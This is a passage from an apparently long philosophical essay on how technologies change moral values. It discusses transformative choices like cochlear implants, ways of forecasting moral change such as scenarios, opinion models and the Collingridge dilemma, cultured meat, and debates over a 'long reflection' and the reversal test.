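The result also depends on which selves count. The calculation above lets the hearing Nora judge a life without the implant, although she will never exist if Nora refuses. If only the selves who would live a given life may judge it, life without the implant scores 70 whatever the weights, and the implant scores higher only if the past and present selves have less than one-ninth of the weight. Rachael Briggs has made a similar proposal, giving priority to preferences that a person actually has at some time over those she would have had only if she had chosen differently.

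Another difficulty is that 10 points may not mean the same to both selves. If each of the later Nora's points is worth only half as much as one of the present Nora's, the two options tie at 45 each when both selves get equal weight. Economists usually measure a person's values by the gambles the person would accept. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a 75% chance of the best result, with the worst result otherwise, the outcome scores 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. This method puts one self's values on a scale but does not show how that scale compares with another self's. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, though philosophers still dispute whether any such method works.

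Randell adds that gambles may measure the wrong thing here. Mountaineers value climbing partly because it is dangerous, so a safe climb with the same view would be worth less to them. If Nora would be proud of having risked her settled life, the risk is part of what makes the implant valuable, and a method that treats chances only as a means to an outcome will get its value wrong.

Paul objects to the whole approach because it requires Nora to treat her future self as another person whose interests she must balance against her own. That is an odd way to think about one's own life, but someone who saves for retirement does something similar, and Pettigrew's method at least makes clear what Nora has to assume to reach an answer.

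### Why later gladness proves little

Most people would give Nora the simpler advice to ask whether she will be glad she got the implant, but this cannot help her choose, because she will be glad of either choice. According to the table, she will be glad if she gets it. If she refuses, she will keep her present values and be glad of that too, since she will still prefer her life without the implant by 70 to 54.

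The political theorist Jon Elster gave another reason for doubt in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive, meaning that it has unintentionally adjusted to what is available. One of his examples is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people became richer but came to want more than they could get. A count of satisfied wants would then favour the older, poorer life, although people may have been content with it only because they could not imagine anything better.

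Hearing people are often quick to apply this to deaf people and assume that Nora values her life at 70 because she has made the best of a loss. Disability advocates reply that being deaf is a difference rather than a misfortune, and that signing communities offer things hearing people don't have. Elster's suspicion applies equally to the later Nora, who has strong reason to persuade herself that an operation she can't fully undo and months of hard practice were worth it.

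Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. A preference that adapted to a lack of options should change back when the options change, whereas a preference learned from experience should persist. So if Nora keeps wearing the device when she could easily take it off and return to her signing friends, that is better evidence of learning than her saying she is glad. It still isn't conclusive, because her old friends may have moved on.

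In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Harman shows that someone can reasonably be glad of a decision later without that gladness justifying the decision. She discusses parents who can have their deaf baby cured. If they don't, they will come to love the particular deaf person their child becomes, and will be glad they didn't choose the cure. Their gladness will be reasonable, because people are right to cherish those they love as they are, even when a different decision would have been better. So the parents can't use their future gladness as a reason not to cure the baby now.

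The same is true of many things Nora will later cherish. If she marries someone she met through a job that required hearing, she is unlikely to wish she had refused the implant, whether or not getting it was a sensible decision.

Later approval of a technology is more convincing when people judge it by values they already had. Patients disliked surgical pain before ether was introduced, and the Browns wanted a child before IVF was available. They were glad afterwards to have got what they had wanted all along, but their approval doesn't show that every moral change that followed was good.

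### From one person to a society

Governments meet the same problem when their policies change people's preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a pension scheme and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) asks whether this means people's judgments before or after the nudge.

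The answer may not matter much for pensions, because most workers want a comfortable old age both before and after they enrol, but it matters a great deal for Nora. A government could nudge deaf adults towards implants or away from them, and in either case point to their later satisfaction as proof of success. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that their test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people may be happy with either choice. They think asking directly which choice gives people more welfare might settle the matter, but admit that such different lives may be impossible to compare.

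Pettigrew accepts that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values, and proposes to judge nudges by the weighted sum instead, but somebody then has to choose the weights. Letting an official decide how much Nora's future self counts is harder to justify than letting Nora decide, especially if the official will be judged by how many people approve afterwards. Companies face the same temptation when they change a default setting, as Facebook did, and then treat continued use as approval.

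A society also has members who never agreed to the change. Sparrow points out in *Defending Deaf Culture* that each successful implant programme leaves fewer people with whom Deaf people can talk in their first language. Suppose so many of Nora's friends get implants that her rating of life without one drops from 70 to 50. The implant, at 54, is now the better choice even by her present values. She would accept it without changing those values, but an observer who counted operations might wrongly conclude that she had come to value hearing.

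Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that value change limits rational planning by groups as well as individuals. Nora's proposed answers are also harder to use when a group is choosing. She may risk her own way of life out of curiosity, but a government can hardly cite curiosity as a reason to risk other people's. Even if later generations approve of the change, their approval does not cancel what earlier people lost, as Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren argue about disruption in general.

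Children can't consent to a technology that will change their values. Surgeons prefer to give deaf children cochlear implants before the age of three, so parents have to decide. Whether children grow up hearing or signing, they will probably be glad of it, and they won't know what the other life would have been like.

Opinion among deaf people has changed since cochlear implants came into use. The US National Association of the Deaf strongly criticised them in 1993. In 2000 it dropped that criticism and instead stressed that parents should make an informed choice after hearing about deaf people's experiences. The revised statement alone doesn't show whether the association's members had learned that implants were better than they had feared or had adjusted to something they could no longer stop.

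Future generations make the choice of weights even more important. Suppose a society faces Nora's table, with one generation that holds the present values and nine later ones that would hold the new values. With equal weights, adopting the technology scores about 70 and refusing it about 43. But most of that lead comes from letting people who would exist only in the changed society judge the unchanged one. If each society is judged only by the generations that would live in it, both options score about 70.

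People born after a technology has spread are also poorly placed to compare the societies before and after it. The later Nora at least remembers being deaf, but these people know the earlier life only from others' accounts, which is Mary's problem in reverse. The participants in a long reflection would face Mary's original problem, because they could know only the lives available so far.

For a few decades after a technology arrives, some people have lived both with and without it. Women who were already adults when the pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 are now in their eighties or older. They can say what it was like to be young without it, but they too now judge those years by values the pill may have helped to change.

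## Whether moral change can be foreseen

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that governments face when they try to control a new technology. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time people know the effects, their jobs, habits and laws depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

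The dilemma becomes harder if the technology also changes the values by which people judge its effects. Even someone who had predicted in 1995 exactly how much people would post about themselves online in 2015 wouldn't have known whether those people would mind. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) extends the dilemma to values. Early on, people do not know which standards they will later apply to a technology, and once they do know, it is hard to change course.

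Most official studies of new technologies avoid this problem by looking at what Swierstra calls hard impacts, measurable harms with an identifiable cause, such as poisoning. He calls changes in people's roles, relationships and norms soft impacts. In 2013 Swierstra estimated that 99% of public attention to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, went to toxic particles and environmental damage. Researchers have since tried several ways of foreseeing soft impacts.

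### Stock arguments

People make much the same arguments about each new technology. In 2007 Swierstra and Arie Rip, who studies science and society, catalogued these arguments, using nanotechnology as their main example.

Promoters first call the technology revolutionary, because they need money and allies. Critics reply that if it is so new, nobody can know its dangers. The promoters then say that it isn't really new, since soot and exhaust fumes have always contained tiny particles. Critics can use this claim against them too, by asking whether we should worry more about exhaust fumes.

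Debates about new technologies usually start with consequences. People dispute whether the promised benefits are plausible, whether they outweigh the costs, and whether they are benefits at all. Deaf critics of cochlear implants, for example, disputed that the implants were a benefit. If arguments about consequences don't settle the matter, people appeal to rights, to fairness between rich and poor, or to their idea of a good life. Promoters of a technology tend to treat ideas of a good life as private opinions, so arguments based on them can drop out of the debate unanswered.

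Two common arguments about new technology are forecasts of moral change. According to the habituation argument, people will get used to a technology and stop objecting to it. According to the corruption argument, they will then accept something worse. Dutch lawmakers took the habituation argument seriously. When they banned the creation of embryos for research in 2002, they required a review after five years to see whether moral opinion had changed. The ban was still in force two decades later.

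The catalogue predicts fairly well what people will say. Arguments about consequences also dominated the debate over growing human tissue in the laboratory, and *From Nano to Quantum* describes the same mixture of hype, hope and fear around quantum technology. But a catalogue this broad would fit almost any debate, and it cannot be used to predict which side will win. People made much the same arguments about IVF and human cloning, yet most societies accepted IVF and rejected cloning.

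### Writing the argument in advance

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, use the stock arguments to write techno-moral scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and a society's morals might change each other. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, sets out their method in three steps:

1. The writers describe the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and regulations it is likely to affect. They may add some history, to show how these have changed before.
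2. They introduce the technology and work out the controversy. They list what its promoters promise, what critics could object and how each side could reply. Published debates and workshops with policy makers supply the material.
3. They decide which resolution of the controversy is most plausible, and describe the norms that people live by afterwards.

An example scenario describes how medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands might develop from 2010 to 2030 as molecular medicine advances, including several possible changes in what people accept.

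The last step is the weakest, because the writers must choose an ending that seems plausible to them at the time. A scenario writer in 1966 who had read the majority report of the pope's commission on birth control would probably have ended the story with the Church accepting the pill.

Brey objects that a scenario predicts what people will argue about, which may not be what matters most. People may overlook a serious problem because the technology is too complicated, or argue fiercely about something they have misunderstood. Brey wants ethicists to look for the real moral problems, whether or not the public will argue about them.

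Brey also describes a more cautious approach, which considers only features that nearly every version of a technology will have. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would leave radioactive waste no matter how engineers designed the reactors. Most of the accurate predictions about IVF were of this kind. The cautious approach misses anything that depends on how people decide to use the technology, which includes most changes in values.

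Some people who use scenarios no longer expect them to come true. *Challenges for the European governance of synthetic biology for human health* treats them as thought experiments, in which people can test their arguments under controlled conditions. Scenarios are easier to defend when used this way, but they no longer serve to predict what people will value.

### Google Glass

Kudina and Verbeek think techno-moral scenarios are too speculative to be reliable. They also criticise the opposite approach, introducing a technology gradually as a social experiment and regulating it along the way, because it gives up on anticipation. They prefer to study people who are just beginning to encounter a technology.

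Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. Google began selling it to selected buyers in 2013 for $1,500, and many people who had never seen a pair discussed it online. Kudina and Verbeek examined these discussions to see what people meant when they said the glasses threatened privacy.

The usual definition of privacy, as control over information about oneself, did not cover all the results. Nickel and colleagues write that people also connected privacy with how they experience and remember events, how they behave in public, and how they communicate and form an identity. Control over information does not explain very well, for example, why someone may feel uneasy talking to a friend who is wearing a camera, even if the friend promises to delete the recording.

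This method can find a new meaning of privacy while the product is still rare. It also depends much less on the researcher's imagination than a scenario does. But people who comment online are not typical of the public, and first reactions may not last. Facebook's News Feed outraged students in 2006, but most of them kept using it.

Google stopped selling the glasses to consumers in January 2015, before they became common, so nobody could compare these early reactions with later ones. Meta has since sold millions of pairs of camera glasses, and researchers could now ask whether people near the wearers still have the worries that Kudina and Verbeek recorded.

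### Forecasting opinion from arguments

Pontus Strimling and colleagues tried to forecast moral opinion statistically, using 44 years of American polls on 74 issues. Their main finding, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, is that a position gains support if it has stronger connections to arguments about harm and fairness than the opposing position has, and that opinion changes faster when this advantage is bigger.

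Their explanation is that almost everybody cares about harm and fairness, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. So when people argue, more of them switch towards the position with the better arguments about harm and fairness than away from it.

A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Let p be the share of people who support a position. Each year a fraction a of its opponents become supporters, and a fraction b of its supporters become opponents:

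next year's p = p + a(1 − p) − bp

In a made-up example, 20% of people support a position at first. Each year, 6% of opponents switch to supporting it (a) and 2% of supporters switch to opposing it (b). Support rises to 24.4% after one year and about 65% after twenty, then levels off at 75%, where equal numbers switch each way. If the other side also has good arguments, so that a is 4% and b is 3%, support reaches only 48% after twenty years and levels off at 57%.

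Strimling attributes the rapid change in American views on gay rights to the kinds of arguments each side used. Supporters of same-sex marriage appealed to fairness, while opponents appealed mostly to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has changed more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. Strimling's model may also help explain why Americans came to accept IVF but hardly changed their minds about discarding embryos, since opponents say that discarding them harms someone.

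Some experimental evidence supports the explanation. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments about nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, but the more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

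Survey evidence is harder to interpret. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) used two large surveys to compare Americans who often discuss politics with those who seldom do. Liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal opinions than those who seldom did, while among conservatives the frequency of discussion made little difference. This fits the model if conservatives hear persuasive arguments on both sides. Another possible explanation is that liberals who often discuss politics are more aware of what other liberals think.

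The model closely matched past polls, but that is easier than forecasting. To measure each position's advantage, the researchers asked people which kinds of argument support it. People who disagree about an issue tend to give similar answers, so the ratings are not just partisan. But people now may connect same-sex marriage with fairness partly because campaigners spent decades describing it as a matter of equal rights. In the early 1970s, many Americans would have called it a question of decency. To rule out that influence, researchers would need ratings from before opinion changed.

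The model also works only for issues that people already argue about. Before a technology exists, there are no polls about it to extrapolate from, though researchers could list the common arguments they expect and ask people to rate them.

### Keeping score

Strimling's team has published its predictions for individual issues, so anyone can compare them with later polls. This is unusual. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* says that it is hard to find a futurist who takes responsibility for past predictions.

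A Dutch research programme planned to check scenarios against history. 4TU.Ethics' *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* describes three projects, on medicines, replacement body parts and preventive medicine. Each would pair a historical case with speculation about a related technology, with the aim of predicting controversies plausibly. History is useful for building such a method but is a weak test of it, because researchers who know what happened will find it difficult to predict anything else.

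Others have compared methods without comparing their forecasts. Floridi and Strait (2020) review the strengths and weaknesses of six ways to foresee ethical problems, and recommend a more focused method for technology companies. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethical foresight in action* reports on a trial with twelve people at a conference in Dubai. Half took part in an ordinary scenario workshop, and the others used a tool for judging how morally plausible each scenario was. After ninety minutes the organisers asked both groups what they thought of the methods. Their answers can show which method people find more useful, but not which one predicts better.

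HLRS's blog post *What is anticipatory ethics about?* criticizes Brey and later reviewers for not measuring how well any forecasting method performs. It also says that scenarios have a bad record, but this is hard to establish without such measurements.

A fair test would be simple. Forecasters would write down what share of people will accept a practice by a certain year, and other researchers would later compare these forecasts with a basic rule, such as assuming that opinion will keep changing as it did over the previous decade. The Dutch scenario about medical experiments ends in 2030, so most of its period has already passed.

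### Cultured meat

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. Some advocates predict that once it becomes a good substitute for farmed meat, people will come to see the treatment of farm animals as wrong, much as wage labour may have helped to turn people against slavery.

There is some psychological evidence that eating meat makes people less concerned about animals. In 2010 Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave students either beef jerky or cashew nuts, then asked them which animals deserved moral concern. The students who had eaten beef chose fewer animals. If so, a meat substitute could make people more concerned about animals, but the effect of one snack in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a society's morals would change.

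Talking about cultured meat may also change how people see ordinary meat. The Dutch researchers Cor van der Weele and Clemens Driessen held group discussions about cultured meat and found that as participants got used to the idea, ordinary meat began to seem stranger. Many already felt torn about meat but kept eating it.

So far hardly anyone has been able to buy cultured meat. Mark Post presented the first cultured hamburger in London in 2013, which cost about €250,000. Singapore approved cultured chicken in 2020 and the United States did so in 2023, but the two American restaurants that served it stopped within about a year. American regulators cleared a cultured salmon in 2025, also sold in small amounts.

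Italy banned cultured meat in 2023, before anyone could sell it there. Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024, and by the end of 2025 seven American states had permanent or temporary bans, including one in Texas that lasts until September 2027. Supporters of these laws appealed to tradition and to farmers' livelihoods. Nickel and colleagues had suggested that the mere prospect of a breakthrough can make people hold more strongly to their current values, and these bans look like an example.

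Attitudes to farm animals have not changed much either. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming. Gallup found that 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 2023, compared with 6% in 1999. In another 2023 American poll, half of adults said they were unlikely to try cultured meat.

None of this refutes the forecast, which applies only if a good, affordable substitute becomes widely available. But the forecast cannot be refuted until somebody specifies how good and how cheap the substitute must be, and how soon attitudes should then change. On Strimling's model, the case for animals should gradually gain support because it is mainly about harm. Farmers who fear for their livelihoods can also appeal to harm and fairness, however, which may slow the change.

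Forecasting the change may also help prevent it. A rancher who believes that a cheap substitute would turn people against ranching has a good reason to support banning the substitute, and a ban would keep people from having the experience that was expected to change their minds.

### Lane's objection

Lane's doubts about anticipating moral disruption apply however good the methods become, because they come from an argument about rules. Lane argues that understanding a rule does not settle the right answer in every new case. If it did, doctors in 1950 could have worked out what the word "dead" implied for a patient on a ventilator just by thinking harder about a concept they already had.

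Lane rejects this view, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a new case people have to interpret the rule. If they use a second rule to interpret the first, they have to interpret that one too, and so on without end. Lane borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, about someone who has never added numbers larger than 57 and now has to add 57 and 68. Nothing in the person's earlier sums proves that the answer is 125 rather than 5. For Lane, 125 is correct because people share a practice in which they agree on what counts as adding.

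Moral concepts depend on the same kind of agreement, which broke down over patients on ventilators. Lane calls the ventilator an occasion for this breakdown rather than its cause. So even someone who knew every future device and its social consequences could not know whether people would still agree on how to apply their concepts. Lane adds that a community often decides only afterwards what the right response was, and that a proposal people come to accept counts as having been right all along.

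Lane admits that this argument leaves his account of disruption unable to explain how technologies cause it, which he thinks a good account should do. Yet the ventilator, unlike the refrigerator, left people unsure of their duties, and this probably had something to do with what the two machines do.

Lane also grants that people's long record of agreement gives them good reason to expect more of it, although it guarantees nothing. The best reply to him is that forecasters do not need a guarantee. If we can reasonably expect agreement in familiar cases, we can also look for cases where it is likely to fail, by describing possible cases in advance and seeing whether people classify them the same way.

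Cultured meat raised a question for Jewish dietary law before most people could buy it. The law forbids eating meat with milk, so rabbis had to decide whether cultured meat counts as meat. In 2023 Israel's chief rabbi, David Lau, judged one company's cultured steak to be neither meat nor dairy, while the Orthodox Union, an American organisation that certifies kosher food, accepted another company's cultured chicken as meat. The rulings may have differed partly because the companies obtained their cells in different ways.

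Lane could answer that this is ordinary disagreement, since the rabbis share a tradition for settling such questions. In his view, heated argument is a normal part of healthy inquiry, and disruption begins only when people no longer agree on what would count as an answer. But researchers can investigate that too, by asking each side what would change its mind and whether the other side would accept the same evidence or authority.

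Such questions work only for cases somebody has thought to describe, and people may answer differently once they have lived with the technology. The questions also don't address Lane's point about correctness, because people could learn in advance exactly where they will disagree and still not know which answer later generations will consider right.

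## Arguments for and against settling values before deployment

A society that can't foresee how a technology will change its values could still postpone the technology to give itself time to think. Under the proposal for a long reflection, all of humanity would do this before taking irreversible steps.

### What could go on during a long reflection

Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that a long reflection, which would begin once humanity was safe from catastrophe, might take "centuries (or more)". MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years.

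*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay, quotes the main conditions that *What We Owe the Future* sets for life during the long reflection. Different cultures would try out different ways of living. People could move between them fairly freely, because migration is some evidence of which societies are better. Nobody would settle other star systems yet. No culture could grow strong enough to conquer the rest, and preventing this might require an international limit on any one country's population.

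Time to think may not be enough to settle values well. Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. In Dai's view, humanity has to correct such flaws before it can safely build very powerful technologies.

Ord replied in a comment on Dai's post that he sees this as part of the same project. He would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as spreading through the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Humanity could adopt one of these once it was sure the risk was low. He would not set up a formal process, because philosophy, politics and religion have brought moral progress over three thousand years without one.

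On this description, the pill, the ventilator and IVF would all have gone ahead. People engaged in a long reflection would still acquire new values from new devices, so the reflection would not prevent technomoral change, but at most keep any one change from becoming permanent.

Ord would make humanity safe before it reflects on its values, but Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until it has largely corrected its flaws. Otherwise, he thinks, it might end the reflection early out of overconfidence. EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions a related objection, that the long-term future may not divide neatly into two stages.

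MacAskill has since moved towards a looser proposal. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 series he wrote with colleagues, argues against expecting people to converge on the right morality and asks whether people with different aims could reach a very good future through trade and compromise. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a state in which society is on track for an excellent future without having chosen one. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. The society would face little risk of catastrophe, still have many possible futures open to it, and hold debates in which better arguments tend to win.

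Ord wants the reflection to come before superintelligence, whereas MacAskill's essay is about the transition to superintelligence and what comes after. People will not know what it is like to live with such machines if they reflect beforehand, but if they wait, the machines may have helped to shape their values.

### The argument from technomoral change

One can state this difficulty as an argument against any early verdict on a technology:

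1. People can learn some of what matters morally about a technology only by using it.
2. Using the technology changes the values by which they judge it.
3. A verdict does not bind people who no longer hold the values it rests on.
4. So a verdict reached before use is uninformed, and even a well-informed one would not bind the people who live afterwards.

It is hard to deny that people learn something from using a technology. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post gives the example of a student who trains for ten years to become a doctor and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. Using a technology can also give people values they had no reason to hold before. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, cites explainability, which people began to value in response to machine-learning systems whose workings they could not see.

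People can sometimes learn from a technology without putting it into general use. A trial with only sixteen premature babies gave doctors good reason to use strong pain relief when they operate on newborns. Some questions need no trial, such as whether a patient's earlier consent covers what a surgeon does once the patient is unconscious. Trials are least informative when a technology's moral effects depend on how many people use it. For example, a small trial of Instagram could not have shown what it is like to be the only student on campus without an account.

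Also, even if the argument is right that some knowledge is missing, that knowledge might not change the verdict. Governments banned blinding lasers without knowing what a war with them would be like, but it is hard to imagine anything they could have learned from such a war that would have made them regret the ban.

The claim that people's values change as they use a technology applies only to technologies they adopt. If a society refuses a technology, the people who later reconsider that refusal have not had their values changed by using it. This may partly explain why some refusals have lasted, though a refusal can last for this reason whether or not it was right. An early decision to permit a technology under certain conditions is much less secure, because the people who enforce the conditions will be living with the technology.

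The third premise is the weakest, because later people may have just got used to the technology, as students got used to Facebook's News Feed, rather than learned something. In that case, they have no more right to overrule the earlier verdict than the earlier people had to impose it. Most people also accept that laws hold until somebody repeals them, even laws that earlier generations passed for reasons few now share. An early verdict could bind later people in the same limited way, by requiring anyone who wants to change it to argue for the change.

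### When waiting is worth the cost

The main reason to decide early, even on poor information, is that some errors can't be reversed. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of benefiting a society by 100 made-up units and a 30% chance of harming it by 200, and that postponing the decision does 10 units of harm.

| What the society does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopts the technology now, with no way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 |
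| Waits, and reflection reveals whether it is good | 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 |
| Waits, learns nothing, and adopts it anyway | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Tries it, and pays 20 to undo it if it is bad | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64 |

Waiting is far better than permanently adopting the technology, but only if reflection can reveal the answer. If people can learn it only through use, they lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing. If they can easily undo the change, trying the technology is slightly better than even the most successful reflection.

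Value change makes trying a technology less attractive, because people who have grown used to a bad one may not want to undo it. If there is a 50% chance that they won't, the value of trying falls from 64 to 37, below the 60 for successful reflection. The argument treats the effect of use on people's values as a reason to ignore early verdicts, but this effect is also a reason not to rely on correcting mistakes later.

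These calculations assume that the technology is good or bad regardless of what people come to think of it. Anyone who rejects this assumption has to specify whose values the calculations use.

Humanity as a whole might lose very little by delaying an irreversible step such as spreading through the galaxy. Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before it lost an appreciable part of its future. But the harms of waiting would fall on the people alive at the time, who might reasonably object to giving up a cure or a longer life for descendants they will never meet.

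### Whether humanity could wait, and whether it should

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would require a world government. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that many small choices by separate people tend to go the same way. Within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody chose as a whole and that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

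Hanson also expects that people would get used to a static world of debate about values and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could then keep it going forever. The argument from technomoral change thus applies to the reflection itself, since debating values for a thousand years could change the people doing it as much as any machine could.

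Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology. That answers the charge that a long reflection would stop all change, but somebody still has to decide which changes are radical enough to delay. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion in which Hanson took part, one reader suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much people would give up to undo a change, and that if there is no limit, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible.

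A treatment that stops ageing might change society permanently, but governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease and also maintain a ban, for thousands of years, on anything that let people live past 120. The temptation would be much greater than with human cloning, which people have continued to refuse partly because so few want a clone.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* makes a different criticism, that people cut off from practical work would reason worse. A firm that misunderstands its customers loses money, and an army that misunderstands its enemy loses battles. Without such pressures, the essay argues, ideas would spread because they are fun to believe or make the people who hold them look good. The essay adds that in an economy without growth, people could get richer only at each other's expense, so they would use moral arguments to claim a bigger share.

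Winning wars does not make a society's values right, as the essay partly concedes. Its more convincing claim is that engineering and trade train people to follow an argument and admit mistakes. But the criticism applies mainly to a period of reflection without economic growth, and Ord's version does not require growth to stop.

According to the essay, two of MacAskill's conditions also conflict. Migration is supposed to show which societies are better, but a limit on population would close the most attractive countries to newcomers. Even without a limit, migration can be misleading, since a society may be pleasant to live in only because it takes resources or people from its neighbours.

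### A test for bias towards the present

People who want to postpone a technology may prefer the current situation simply because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as preferring an option for no better reason than that it is already in place. It cites a study in which two groups of California electricity customers, one with a more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with the more reliable supply and about 58% of the other group wanted to keep what they had, while fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

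Bostrom and Ord propose a test for people who think that changing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. Suppose someone thinks society would be worse off if a safe treatment made everyone more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether society would also be worse off if everyone became less intelligent. Most people would say yes, and they then have to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which is true of very few possible levels. If they can't, they are probably biased toward the present level.

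People can sometimes explain why something should stay as it is. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. The difficulty of making a change may also outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States switched to metric units, or the change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord think none of these explanations shows that human intelligence should stay at its current level.

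Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment to account for the drawbacks of change itself. A poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears. If nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, so they conclude that the higher level of intelligence must be worth having.

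The reversal test can also expose bias after a technology has spread. Someone who thinks teenagers would be worse off with either less or more social media should be able to explain why the present amount is right.

The test has several limits. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less decisive for large changes, since the best level more plausibly lies somewhere within a wide range. They also consider only consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless, so the test does not address Kass's claim that making a child in a laboratory changes what it means to have one. The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, and cloning a child has no obvious opposite.

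The test's most serious limit appears when a technology would change people's values. Someone who cares deeply about privacy will usually think it bad if people came to care less about it, and may also think it bad if they became obsessed with it. Judged by almost anyone's present values, other values look worse, so objecting to change in both directions is not a sign of bias. The test works best when people keep the same standards throughout, and a value-changing technology may prevent that.

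Ord helped devise the reversal test fourteen years before he proposed the long reflection. The two are compatible, because under the test people must justify preferring the status quo, and the danger of an irreversible mistake may be a good justification. But Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is not a good reason, since an unpredictable change may turn out much better than expected.

### Should expected moral change count now?

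If people condemn something but predict that their grandchildren will approve of it, they might prepare for the change, try to prevent it, or simply become less confident in their present values. Danaher and Hopster's *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* sorts such responses partly by whether they concern action or belief. Two of the positions it discusses are moral conservatism, which favours keeping current norms, and moral accelerationism, which favours hastening the change.

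In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2022), Danaher argues that the right response to future moral change depends on how confident people are about what will happen. If they know only that some of their values will change, they have reason to be humble but can't adopt the new values early, because they don't know what these are. If they know which value will change and how, they can ask whether to help the change along.

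Past moral overconfidence is a reason for humility about current moral views. Williams notes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that the Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They had made progress, but they did not see how much more was needed.

People's later approval of a moral change is evidence that the change was good only if the approval comes from learning. According to *Predicting Future Morality*, Hanson thinks changing circumstances explain recent shifts in moral attitudes better than progress in moral reasoning does. If he is right, predicting what people will value in 2100 depends more on predicting their circumstances than on predicting what they will learn about morality.

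If we forecast that people will come to accept a new technology, it matters why they will. If an existing argument will persuade them, we can judge that argument now, and the forecast adds little. If new evidence will persuade them, as the birth of healthy children did with IVF, the forecast is a reason to look for that evidence sooner. If they will merely get used to the technology, their approval should count for little.

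### Values, limits and procedures

The argument from technomoral change is strongest against fixing final values, for example by deciding that the future should contain as much pleasure as possible. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant imagines someone who sends out machines to fill the universe with pleasure but does not survive to discover that this was not what they wanted. MacAskill thinks that any perfect society people designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants.

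A society can instead limit what people may do because it doesn't yet know enough, without first agreeing on final values. The American commission on cloning, for example, opposed any attempt to clone a child because of the danger, while its members still disagreed about other objections. A limit that proves too strict is usually easier to remove than the things it prevented would have been to undo. But people may suffer in the meantime, as patients waiting for kidneys do where paying for them is banned.

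A society can instead settle on a procedure for reconsidering its values, as the Dutch did when they scheduled a review of their ban on creating embryos for research. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared his approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which established a way of making decisions rather than a particular outcome. Prospect similarly recommends settling "meta-values", such as openness to argument, rather than particular views about politics, sex or religion.

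The US Constitutional Convention illustrates how procedures favour whoever writes them and can protect a terrible practice from revision. Enslaved people had no vote, and the constitution the convention wrote barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

They are also not neutral between values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's view that if some values are going to become permanent anyway, they should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The essay argues that he pays too little attention to conscience. Someone who believes God has forbidden contraception does not think the question should stay open to better arguments. Paul VI's own commission was a careful procedure, and he overruled it for roughly this reason.

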